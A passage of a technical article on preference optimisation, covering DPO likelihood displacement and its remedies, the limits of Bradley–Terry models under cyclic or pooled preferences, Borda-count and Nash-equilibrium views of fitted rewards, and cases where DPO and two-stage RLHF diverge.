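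Label smoothing can also use grades if each pair has its own ε. If "slightly better" is treated as a 60% preference and "much better" as 95%, the best margins are the log-odds of those probabilities, 0.41 and 2.94. Mistral's loss for Ministral 3 is similar, weighting both responses by a reward model's estimated probabilities. *SP^2DPO* (2026) instead gives each pair its own β, based on the meaning and reliability of the preference. That changes how strongly a pair affects training, but with a single binary label the best margin is still infinite.

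## Why the winning response can become less likely

During training on preference pairs, the winning responses often become less probable even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It can happen with the DPO loss because that loss depends only on the odds between the two responses. If a prompt has three possible responses and the training pair contains two of them, both can lose probability to the third while the loss falls, provided the losing response's probability shrinks by a larger factor than the winning one's.

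| | Winner | Loser | Third response | Pair odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.67 |
| First trained policy | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 6 |
| Second trained policy | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 6 |

Both trained policies have 3.6 times the reference policy's pair odds, so at β = 1 both have a margin of 1.28 and a loss of 0.245. One makes the winning response more probable, while the other moves nearly all the probability to a response that no judge has seen.

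Either policy could be the right answer. By the formula for the RLHF optimum, the first is optimal at β = 1 if the third response scores 0.22 higher than the winner, and the second is optimal if that response scores 3.66 higher. The pair contains no information about that score. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* proves the general version. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, we can multiply the probabilities of all the compared responses to a prompt by the same factor and spread the remaining probability over other texts in any way, and the new policy will also minimise the loss, provided its probabilities sum to 1.

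There is also a reason to expect winning responses to become less likely on average. The average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from the reference policy equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the winners, which makes the winners resemble its samples, so their average log-probability should drop as the policy moves away from the reference. *MaPPO* (2025) attributes this argument, and the conclusion that the fall is inevitable, to Rafailov and colleagues. That conclusion seems too strong, because the winners only approximate samples from the reference policy, and DPO pushes up the probability of exactly those samples that won.

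### How one training step can lower both responses

Gradient descent makes the fall more likely when the two responses resemble each other. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the winner's and loser's log-probabilities with respect to the network's parameters. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, work out the effect of one small DPO step. Up to a shared positive factor, the log-probabilities change by

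winner: ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l

loser: g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²

The dot product g_w·g_l measures how far a change that helps one response also helps the other. If the winner's gradient has length 1, the loser's has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, the dot product is 1.8. The winner then changes by −0.8 and the loser by −2.2, so both fall while the margin grows. With a cosine of 0.4, the winner would rise by 0.2. The winner can fall only if the loser's gradient is longer than its own, however similar their directions are.

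The winning and losing responses have similar gradients when they share wording. If both open with the same words, those tokens contribute equally to both gradients and cancel. After the responses diverge, the same words appear in slightly different contexts. The network represents these contexts similarly, so lowering a word's probability in the loser also lowers it in the winner. The loser's gradient tends to be larger when the loser has more tokens or less probable ones.

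Pairs for different prompts can also interfere with each other. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* compares one step on a single pair with one step on a whole batch. The single-pair step made the winner and a response similar in meaning to it more likely, and the loser less likely. After the batch step, many winners were less likely than before.

### One prompt and one token

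Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur without a large dataset or long responses. Their prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement, and each answer was a single token. After fine-tuning each model on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time and recorded the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability. They then averaged these drops over ten prompts.

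| Model | Winner over loser | Winner's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

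Displacement is called benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the winner, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The fourth row shows a large but benign fall in the winner's probability. The second row shows a catastrophic one, where training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" led it to give the opposite answer, "Yes".

Their theory explains how this can happen. The network represents the text so far as a hidden vector h. Each token has an output vector W, and its raw score is the dot product W·h. When responses are one token long, the policy's log-odds of the winning response over the losing one are (W_w − W_l)·h, so a training step moves h in the direction W_w − W_l. This also raises the score of any other token whose output vector points the same way.

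Suppose one direction represents how negative an answer is, with a value of 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". Moving from "Never" towards "No" makes the answer less negative, and continuing the same way leads to "Yes". Each unit of movement changes the raw scores by −1, −2 and +1. If the three answers start with probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, two units of movement change these to 0.24, 0.004 and 0.76. The odds of "No" over "Never" rise from 8.5 to 63, as the loss requires, even though "No" has become less likely. In a real network, training also changes the output vectors, which raises the winning response's probability, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

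For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S_w be the sum of the hidden vectors along the winner and S_l the sum along the loser. The score is

CHES = S_w·S_l − ‖S_w‖²

This score has the same form as Jian and colleagues' expression with its sign reversed, so a high score predicts that the winning response will become less likely. The score also depends on response length. If every hidden vector were the same unit vector, a winner of 100 tokens and a loser of 120 would score 12,000 − 10,000 = 2,000, and swapping them would give −2,400. Real hidden vectors are far from identical, but over 99% of their dot products were positive for Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, and high-scoring pairs tended to have longer losers.

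To test the score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, then trained three models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the more the probability of its winning responses fell, without exception, and in the lowest-scoring groups that probability rose. Neither the edit distance between two responses nor the similarity of their final hidden vectors predicted the drops.

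### Probability moving to the likeliest answer

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) offers another explanation, called the squeezing effect. A gradient step of size s against a losing token with probability p lowers its raw score by s(1 − p). It also raises every other token's raw score by s times its current probability, so the most likely of these tokens gains most. Suppose the most likely token has probability 0.90, the winner 0.08 and the loser 0.02. A step of size 1 against the loser alone changes these to 0.959, 0.038 and 0.003, which more than halves the winner's probability.

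But DPO also pushes the winner up. For one-token responses, the terms that depend on current probabilities cancel, leaving a push of +s on the winner's raw score and −s on the loser's. The same step now gives probabilities of 0.800, 0.193 and 0.007. Razin and colleagues prove that the winner's probability cannot fall in this setting if the hidden vector stays fixed, so squeezing alone cannot explain their one-token results. With longer responses, the two pushes act in different contexts and need not cancel, so squeezing may still contribute.

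Measurements on whole responses fit this. Ren and Sutherland tracked various rewordings of the winners and losers, and none became more probable during DPO. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports the same pattern for computer programs, with the probabilities of the losers and their variants falling most. Jian and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to 11 × 12. They left the model's most likely response out of the pairs, but its probability rose anyway, although in this case the winners also became more probable.

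The squeezing effect is strongest when the loser is already improbable under the policy, as is often the case when another model wrote it. This may be one reason why training on the policy's own responses tends to work better. To reduce the effect, Ren and Sutherland fine-tune on the losers as well as the winners before DPO, so that the losers are no longer so improbable when DPO starts to lower their probability.

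### Training a model to refuse, with the opposite result

The most serious case Razin and colleagues report is in safety training. They took two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, and sampled two responses from each model to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. They labeled a refusal as preferred over a response that complied, and used a reward model to choose when both responses were of the same kind. Training with DPO on these pairs lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

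For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs resembled a preference for "No" over "Never". Pairs of refusals had high CHES scores, as did pairs of compliant responses. Training on either kind alone also lowered the refusal rates.

The researchers then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. Training on these raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more of the data the rates dropped again. Adding a supervised term on the winner also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Because the lowest-scoring pairs mostly contained one refusal and one compliant response, filtering by labels for refusal and compliance might have worked nearly as well here. The CHES score should be more useful where no such labels exist.

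Some researchers object to discarding 85% or more of a dataset. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps difficult pairs and introduces them through a curriculum. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, use similar pairs without taking a gradient of the loss on them. Their method tries small random changes to the model, checks whether each one makes the winning response more likely and the losing response less likely, and combines the results into an update. They report improvements over existing methods on models from five families.

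### Changing the loss

Most other remedies change the loss. In the table, a is the log of the ratio of the winner's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, and b is the same quantity for the loser. DPO's margin is β(a − b), and displacement means a is negative.

| Remedy | Change to DPO |
|---|---|
| Likelihood term | Adds −α log π(y_w given x) to the loss |
| DPO-Positive | Subtracts βλ max(0, −a) from the margin |
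| C-3DPO, logarithmic | Adds λ(a + b)² to the loss |
| C-3DPO, total probability | Adds λ times the squared change in the log of the pair's total probability |
| N-DPO | Length-normalises DPO and adds the same kind of penalty on the length-normalised total |
| SquaredPO | Replaces a with a·e^(−a), and b with b·e^(−b) |

The likelihood term is the supervised loss that ORPO also contains. In the earlier example with gradients of lengths 1 and 2, at β = 0.1 and a margin of 0, an α of 0.04 would be enough to stop the winner from becoming less likely. However, the term keeps pulling the policy towards the winner even when the winner has not become less likely and better responses exist.

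DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty to DPO only when the winner is below its starting probability. Suppose the winner's log-probability has fallen by 2 and the loser's by 10. The winner's lead under DPO is 8, but with λ = 5 DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty of 10, so the pair counts as wrongly ranked. Until the winner returns to its starting probability, its gradient has 1 + λ times the loser's weight. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) instead weakens the loser's gradient. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reports that its own method consistently beat both DPO-Positive and DPO with a likelihood term on UltraFeedback with Llama 3 8B.

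In *C-3DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to having one equation for two unknown probabilities, and add a second. If the pair's total probability must stay the same and the odds must be 6, the opening example has only one solution, with 0.686 for the winner, 0.114 for the loser and 0.20 for the third response. They prove that if such a constraint holds exactly at the optimum, the winner's probability must rise and the loser's must fall. The logarithmic version instead keeps the product of the two probabilities fixed. It has no solution in the opening example, because the two probabilities would have to add up to 1.11, but long texts with tiny probabilities don't have this problem.

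In practice, C-3DPO uses a penalty, so the winning response can still become less likely. The researchers trained Zephyr 7B on UltraFeedback and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare its responses with those of a DPO model. The logarithmic versions did better than those that preserve the total, and they also scored above DPO and DPO-Positive on MT-Bench. On summaries of Reddit posts, the improvement over DPO appeared at higher sampling temperatures.

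In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) use length-normalised probabilities because whole-response probabilities are very sensitive to length. As a result, their penalty no longer conserves ordinary probability. If two responses of 420 tokens go from 0.80 per token each to 0.81 and 0.79, the length-normalised total is unchanged, but the combined chance of generating either one grows about 92-fold. The penalty preserves something closer to the model's average confidence in the tokens. In their tests with the penalty, DPO kept winning responses at about their original likelihood. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks.

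Jian and colleagues instead penalise the model whenever the loser's gradient is longer than the winner's. A small step cannot make the winning response less likely when its gradient is at least as long as the loser's. They combine the penalty with supervised fine-tuning and report better reasoning and summaries than with DPO.

### A different penalty for leaving the reference policy

A more theoretical remedy replaces the KL divergence in the RLHF objective. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) considers penalties of the form Σ π_ref f(t), where t is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence uses f(t) = t log t. Each suitable f gives a loss like DPO's, with β f′(t) as the score.

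The researchers prove that the same loss also solves a different problem, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset scores at least as high as those inside, the best policy for this second problem lowers the probability of every response in the dataset to at most c times its reference value, where c is the value of t at which f is smallest. For f(t) = t log t, c is 1/e, or about 0.37, so even the winning response loses at least 63% of its reference probability. Avoiding this requires an f whose minimum is at t = 1 or above, but they do not prove that this condition is sufficient.

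Their choice, f(t) = (log t)²/2, has its minimum at 1 and gives a loss called SquaredPO. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the model before this training. They also tested χPO, an earlier method which uses a different divergence.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
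| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

With DPO, 99.63% of the winning responses whose probability fell during the first training pass kept falling in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% for SquaredPO. None of the methods improved much on the original model, so SquaredPO's advantage was mainly that longer training did not harm the model.

Part of that advantage may come from stopping earlier. The researchers used settings chosen for DPO, including β = 0.01. With that β, if the winner's probability stays the same and the loser becomes 148 times less probable, SquaredPO's margin is 7.4 and its loss is almost zero. DPO would need to change the log-odds by 742 to reach the same margin. Tuning β separately for each loss would show more clearly how much the shape of the divergence matters.

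### When a fall does no harm

Displacement is most harmful when few responses are acceptable. Razin and colleagues suggest that this is why DPO often makes models worse at mathematics, where almost any response that gains probability at the expense of a correct one is wrong. Open-ended requests have many good responses, and the researchers take DPO's success at general instruction following as a sign that displacement is often harmless there.

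A large fall can also come from very few tokens. Im and colleagues compared each token's log-probability before and after DPO. Most changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell furthest in each response typically dropped by about 10. A drop of 10 in one token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less probable, even if the model would still write the rest much the same way. This helps explain how responses can improve while the recorded winners become less likely. But the token that falls could sometimes be the one that begins a refusal.

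Some evidence suggests that the fall can be useful. Asadi and colleagues observed that the best models usually came from raising the probability of some responses outside the pairs, rather than raising the winner's probability as far as possible. In the first pass of Pipano and colleagues' experiment, DPO lowered the winners' probabilities more than SquaredPO did but produced slightly better summaries, although the difference was within the noise. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's push towards winners from its push against losers. On examples like the training data, the push towards winners accounted for most of DPO's effect. On unfamiliar examples, the push against losers also shaped the model later in training, which may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning.

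The winning responses used to train Olmo 3, for example, helped it in DPO but not in further fine-tuning. A remedy that forced the model to imitate those responses more closely could have removed the benefit.

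## When preferences do not fit a single score

In the Bradley–Terry model, a judge's log-odds are differences between scores, and around any three responses those differences cancel:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

The log-odds must therefore add up to zero around every triangle of responses. Suppose judges prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. Each preference has log-odds of 1.386, so the model requires log-odds of 2.77 for A over C, or 94%. If judges prefer A to C only 85% of the time, the log-odds are 1.735, and the sum around the triangle is 1.386 + 1.386 − 1.735 = 1.04 instead of zero.

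The model can never fit a cycle, in which most judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because it requires the three log-odds to sum to zero and all three are positive. It also fails in the example, where most judges prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, because the first two rates allow only a 94% rate for A over C.

The residue of 1.04 is the natural log of the ratio between the probabilities of the two possible cycles when a judge makes the three comparisons independently. The choices form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 9.6%, and the opposite cycle with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.85 = 3.4%. The ratio is 2.8, or e^1.04. A Bradley–Terry judge also produces some cycles by chance, but the two directions are equally likely.

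### Triangle-curl and the loss that remains

Wills and colleagues call the sum around a triangle its curl. Their measure of misfit, the triangle-curl I, is the average squared curl over three responses drawn independently for a random prompt. It is zero exactly when the preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model. They use it to bound the excess loss, which is the amount by which the logistic loss exceeds that of a predictor that outputs the judge's log-odds for every pair.

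The upper bound takes three steps.

1. No scores can match log-odds with a non-zero curl. In the example, the scores with the smallest squared error miss each of the three log-odds by 0.35, a third of the residue. In general, the average squared miss is I/3.
2. The second derivative of the logistic loss is at most ¼, so missing the judge's log-odds by an amount e adds at most e²/8 to the loss.
3. The best possible scores therefore have an excess loss of at most I/24. A network that cannot produce those scores adds up to one eighth of its own mean squared error in reproducing their differences.

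There is also a lower bound, δ²I/6, which holds if all the true and predicted preference probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ.

If the three responses in the example are equally common, three independent draws are all different 2/9 of the time, and the curl is zero otherwise. That gives I = 0.24 and an upper bound of 0.010. If predictions stay between 5% and 95%, the lower bound is only 0.0001, though it would be 0.0019 if the proof did not round δ(1 − δ) down to δ². The true minimum is 0.0058, which the model reaches by predicting 75%, 75% and 90%. The model still gives the right response the higher probability in every pair, so the misfit distorts the strength of the preferences but does not reduce accuracy.

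A larger network does not remove this error. Wills and colleagues show that, for a standard type of network, the part of the bound due to limited capacity shrinks towards zero as depth and width grow, provided the best scores vary smoothly. The term I/24 stays the same because it depends only on the judge. A network of any size produces one score per response, so the score differences sum to zero around every triangle. With limited data, extra capacity can also increase the estimation error.

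For networks, the lower bound assumes that scores are clipped to a fixed range and that no preference probability comes within some fixed distance of 0 or 1. Without clipping, the theorem no longer gives the size of the error, but some error must remain, because predictions that approached the true log-odds would also have to approach the curl of those log-odds. The whole analysis also assumes that the order in which a judge sees two responses doesn't matter, and that both responses come independently from the same distribution. Olmo 3's pairs don't meet the second assumption.

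### Judges who fit the model until someone pools them

A single score can fail to fit preferences even if every judge follows a Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose A is accurate and polite, B is polite but inaccurate, and C is neither. Half the judges care only about accuracy and half only about politeness, and each quality is worth 4 points to those who care about it.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
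|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who value accuracy | 98% | 50% | 98% |
| Judges who value politeness | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| All judges | 74% | 74% | 98% |

From the two rates of 74%, the model predicts 89% for A over C instead of 98%, because pooling averages probabilities and the logistic function is curved. The average score gap between A and B is 2, which would correspond to 88%, but averaging the probabilities of 98% and 50% gives 74%.

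Pooling can also create cycles. Suppose three equal groups rank the responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, with neighbours 4 points apart in score. Together they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 65% of the time. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if each judge ranks the responses in a random order, the probability that the responses contain a majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as their number grows. This assumption is extreme, since real judges agree that a correct answer is better than gibberish.

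In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split the excess loss into an embedding loss, which comes from features that fail to distinguish some responses, and an agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no scores can fit. Richer features reduce the embedding loss but can expose more cycles. In their example, three responses form a cycle in which each is preferred to the next two-thirds of the time. If the features cannot tell two of the responses apart, they hide the cycle and the excess is all embedding loss, whereas features that distinguish all three make it all agreement cost.

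The total is 0.057 per pair in both cases, which points to a limit of the argument. With unlimited data and a flexible enough scoring layer, richer features cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because the layer can ignore them. Dong and colleagues tested reward models and DPO on synthetic preferences and on data about jokes, sushi and chatbot conversations. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. The total presumably rose beyond that point because of how they fitted the scores, not because of the cycles themselves.

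### What the fitted score measures

Pukdee and colleagues showed that minimising the loss still gives the closest Bradley–Terry model when the model does not fit. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) work out how that closest model ranks responses when there is hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity or instructions. They prove that if every pair appears equally often in the data, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, which is a response's average win rate against the others.

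At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero, so each response's predicted win rates must have the same total as its actual ones. In the first example, A's actual rates are 80% and 85%, and its predicted rates are 75% and 90%. Both pairs add up to 165%. A higher score raises every predicted rate, so the response with the highest total gets the highest score.

Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 51 of 100 judges rank three responses A, B, C and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 51% of the time. B beats A 49% of the time and always beats C, so B has the highest average win rate, 74.5%. B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and 49 judges rank A last. But the result depends on how often C appears in the data, and A would score highest if C made up less than 2% of the compared responses. Judges can also gain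 by lying. If the 51 judges claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 49% and A, their favorite, would win.

Neither majorities nor Borda counts show how much a choice matters to each judge. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and slightly annoyed by information about grants for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing this information and 20% gain 50, it provides an average benefit of 9.2 units but wins only 20% of comparisons. The paper proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. Ordinary preference learning does recover it if the hidden variation is independent and identically distributed across responses and its distribution meets a mild condition on shape.

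Their test on real data used HH-RLHF, in which some judges chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. They trained reward models on the helpfulness data, the harmlessness data, and both together, then checked which of two responses to a jailbreak prompt each model scored higher. Jailbreak prompts are designed to get around a model's safety training. They also trained a version that predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number.

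| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, standard use | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row ranks responses by the first percentile of the predicted distribution, which penalises responses that satisfy one aim and violate the other. Developers who know which instructions each judge had could train two reward models and combine them, but datasets often lack that information.

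### How much benefit a single score can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the damage by its effect on users' average utility. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between two responses by a Bradley–Terry model, with log-odds equal to k times the difference in utility. A training method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves.

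With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below about k/2, even with unlimited users, because populations with different average utilities can produce the same win rates. For RLHF without a limit on the distance from the reference policy, the worst-case distortion is at least about k and at most about k²/4. In the paper's setting, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

With such a limit, the worst case grows exponentially in k. The following numbers illustrate their construction at k = 10.

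| | Share of users | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99.98% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 0.02% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both A and B almost always lose to C, but B loses slightly less often because the minority strongly prefers it. If C appears in the data 30,000 times as often as A or B, the comparisons with C outweigh the direct ones between A and B, and B gets a higher score than A. C scores highest, so the policy would write C if it could. But if the reference policy almost never writes C, the limit leaves only A and B, and RLHF produces B. B's average utility is 0.0002, which is 500 times lower than A's 0.1.

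The construction needs a response that dominates the comparisons but that the reference policy almost never produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the exponential loss can occur when the compared responses are sampled from the reference policy. If it cannot, sampling pairs this way would protect against the worst of these failures.

### Policies that no other policy beats

A preference model takes both responses as input and predicts η directly, so its predictions don't have to satisfy the triangle condition. However, it needs more evaluations to rank many responses. A reward model scores 64 responses in 64 evaluations, while a preference model needs 2,016 to compare every pair.

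*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that needs less compute, the General Preference Model, which gives each response a vector and computes the log-odds from the two vectors. In two dimensions, with vectors of length 1, the log-odds can be the sine of the angle from one vector to the other. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time. The paper's own model adds an ordinary score difference to this cyclic term, so that one response can also beat every response in a cycle. On RewardBench 2, the paper reports a gain of 1.23% over the baselines with a 2-billion-parameter model, so the cyclic term helped only slightly.

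A preference model leaves open what the policy should maximise. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat training as a game between two policies. Each writes a response, and the payoff is the probability that a judge prefers it. They look for the policy with the best worst case:

the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all rival policies π′, of P(π ≻ π′)

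The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all at the same rate, then any policy that always produces the same response loses to another policy, as always producing A loses to always producing C. The solution therefore produces each response a third of the time. IPO also maximises a win rate, but against a fixed distribution of responses.

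Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy represents diverse judges better than a policy that maximises the fitted score. In their example, the combined preferences of three groups of judges form a cycle. If the groups make up 30.3%, 34.8% and 34.8% of the judges, the Nash policy produces the three responses 34.8%, 34.8% and 30.3% of the time. The score-maximising policy always produces the same response, and a tiny change in group sizes can change which one. That comparison leaves out the KL penalty. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, RLHF would produce the responses about 44%, 24% and 32% of the time, and these percentages would also change smoothly with the group sizes.

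The Nash policy can be less inclusive than Borda count. With the 51 judges who rank A first and the 49 who rank it last, it always outputs A. For the admissions chatbot, it would leave out the grant information, because it follows the majority when there are two options. Its advantage is in the worst case. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds about k/2, for any reference policy and any way of pairing responses in the data. At k = 10, it achieves at least a fifth of the best possible average utility, even in the example where RLHF loses a factor of 500.

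Finding the Nash policy is harder than minimising a loss on stored pairs. Throughout training, the policy and a rival policy have to generate new responses for the preference model to compare, and the rival changes as the policy improves. In many algorithms for such games, only the average of all past policies converges, and storing the many copies of a language model needed to compute it is impractical. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, uses a mixture of the current and initial policies as the rival. They prove that the latest policy converges if it can be any distribution over responses, a condition that real networks are not guaranteed to meet. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that adding a KL penalty gives the game a single solution. Later methods such as SPPO and INPO also train on preference probabilities instead of scores.

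### How far real preferences depart from the model

Most preference datasets can't be used to detect a curl, because they contain only one pair per prompt and detecting a curl requires three. Wills and colleagues leave a practical method for estimating triangle-curl to future work. The available measurements come from AI judges and leaderboards.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare three chatbots' responses to the same prompts, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's averaged preferences formed a cycle on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when the three chatbots were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that coin flips would produce. These figures use the judge's stated probabilities, so they reflect real violations of the single-score model. But when Xu and colleagues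 averaged over all prompts, no cycles remained among the chatbots.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates are harder to interpret because they count individual choices, which can form cycles by chance even when the underlying preferences fit a single score. For example, a Bradley–Terry judge that prefers A to B 80% of the time, B to C 80% of the time and A to C 94% of the time would produce a cycle 7.5% of the time.

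A single AI judge can also behave like a group whose members disagree. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in a model's repeated choices as a mixture of several orderings, each consistent on its own. However, *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) found that after a truncation step, Bradley–Terry scores predicted new comparisons by AI judges no worse than each pair's past win rate did.

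In the largest test with human judges, *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous responses from two language models. For each kind of pair, they estimated a multiplier on the log-odds implied by the models' scores, set to 1 for unrelated models. The multiplier was 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for two sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes that were not ties, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. The gap is 0.19 in log-odds, compared with 1.04 in the invented example.

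A likely explanation is that the errors in judging two responses are not independent, a problem that worried Thurstone. Similar models share many qualities that people might like or dislike, and these cancel when someone compares their responses directly. The remaining differences decide the vote more consistently. In Thurstone's model, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between the errors, if errors for unrelated models are uncorrelated. Similar wording also predicted more decisive votes. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed the same pattern, with multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17.

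Bakshi and colleagues found that allowing cycles in the preference model barely improved predictions of new votes. A correction with four to six parameters roughly halved the error in the odds between related models but barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

Their scores are for whole models, averaged over many prompts, whereas DPO and reward models score individual responses to one prompt. They hypothesize that the same effect occurs with individual responses. Developers often sample both responses in a pair from one policy, which makes them even more alike than two versions of a model. If judges are more decisive about such pairs, a loss that applies the same scale to every pair will misestimate how strong the preferences are, even when it ranks the responses correctly.

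## When DPO and two-stage RLHF give different policies

DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimum if the judge follows a Bradley–Terry model, the policy can be any distribution over responses, and unlimited comparisons cover all responses. In practice, the policy is a network with a limited number of parameters, the pairs contain almost none of the possible responses, and the model has to generalise from them to new text. Any of these can lead the two methods to different policies.

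### Policies that cannot express the true scores

With unlimited labels, minimizing the logistic loss gives the scores closest to the judge's, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. DPO minimizes the same loss, but only over the implicit rewards of policies that its network can represent. Gopalan and colleagues show that if these rewards don't include the true scores, DPO's result depends on which pairs appear most often in the dataset.

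Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true scores 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it gives each response probability 1/3. Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. No value of θ puts both A and B above C, so the implicit rewards cannot match the true scores.

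Suppose β = 2 and nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. The judge's log-odds of preferring A to C are 1, so DPO sets βθ = 1, which gives θ = 0.5. This raises A to 51% and cuts B, the best response, to 19%. The average score falls from 1 to 0.88, even with unlimited labels from an ideal Bradley–Terry judge.

| Method | A | B | C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
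| DPO, mostly A against C | 51% | 19% | 31% | 0.88 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 27% | 41% | 33% | 1.08 |
| AuxDPO, any mix of pairs | 25% | 42% | 33% | 1.09 |
| Two-stage RLHF | 23% | 45% | 32% | 1.13 |

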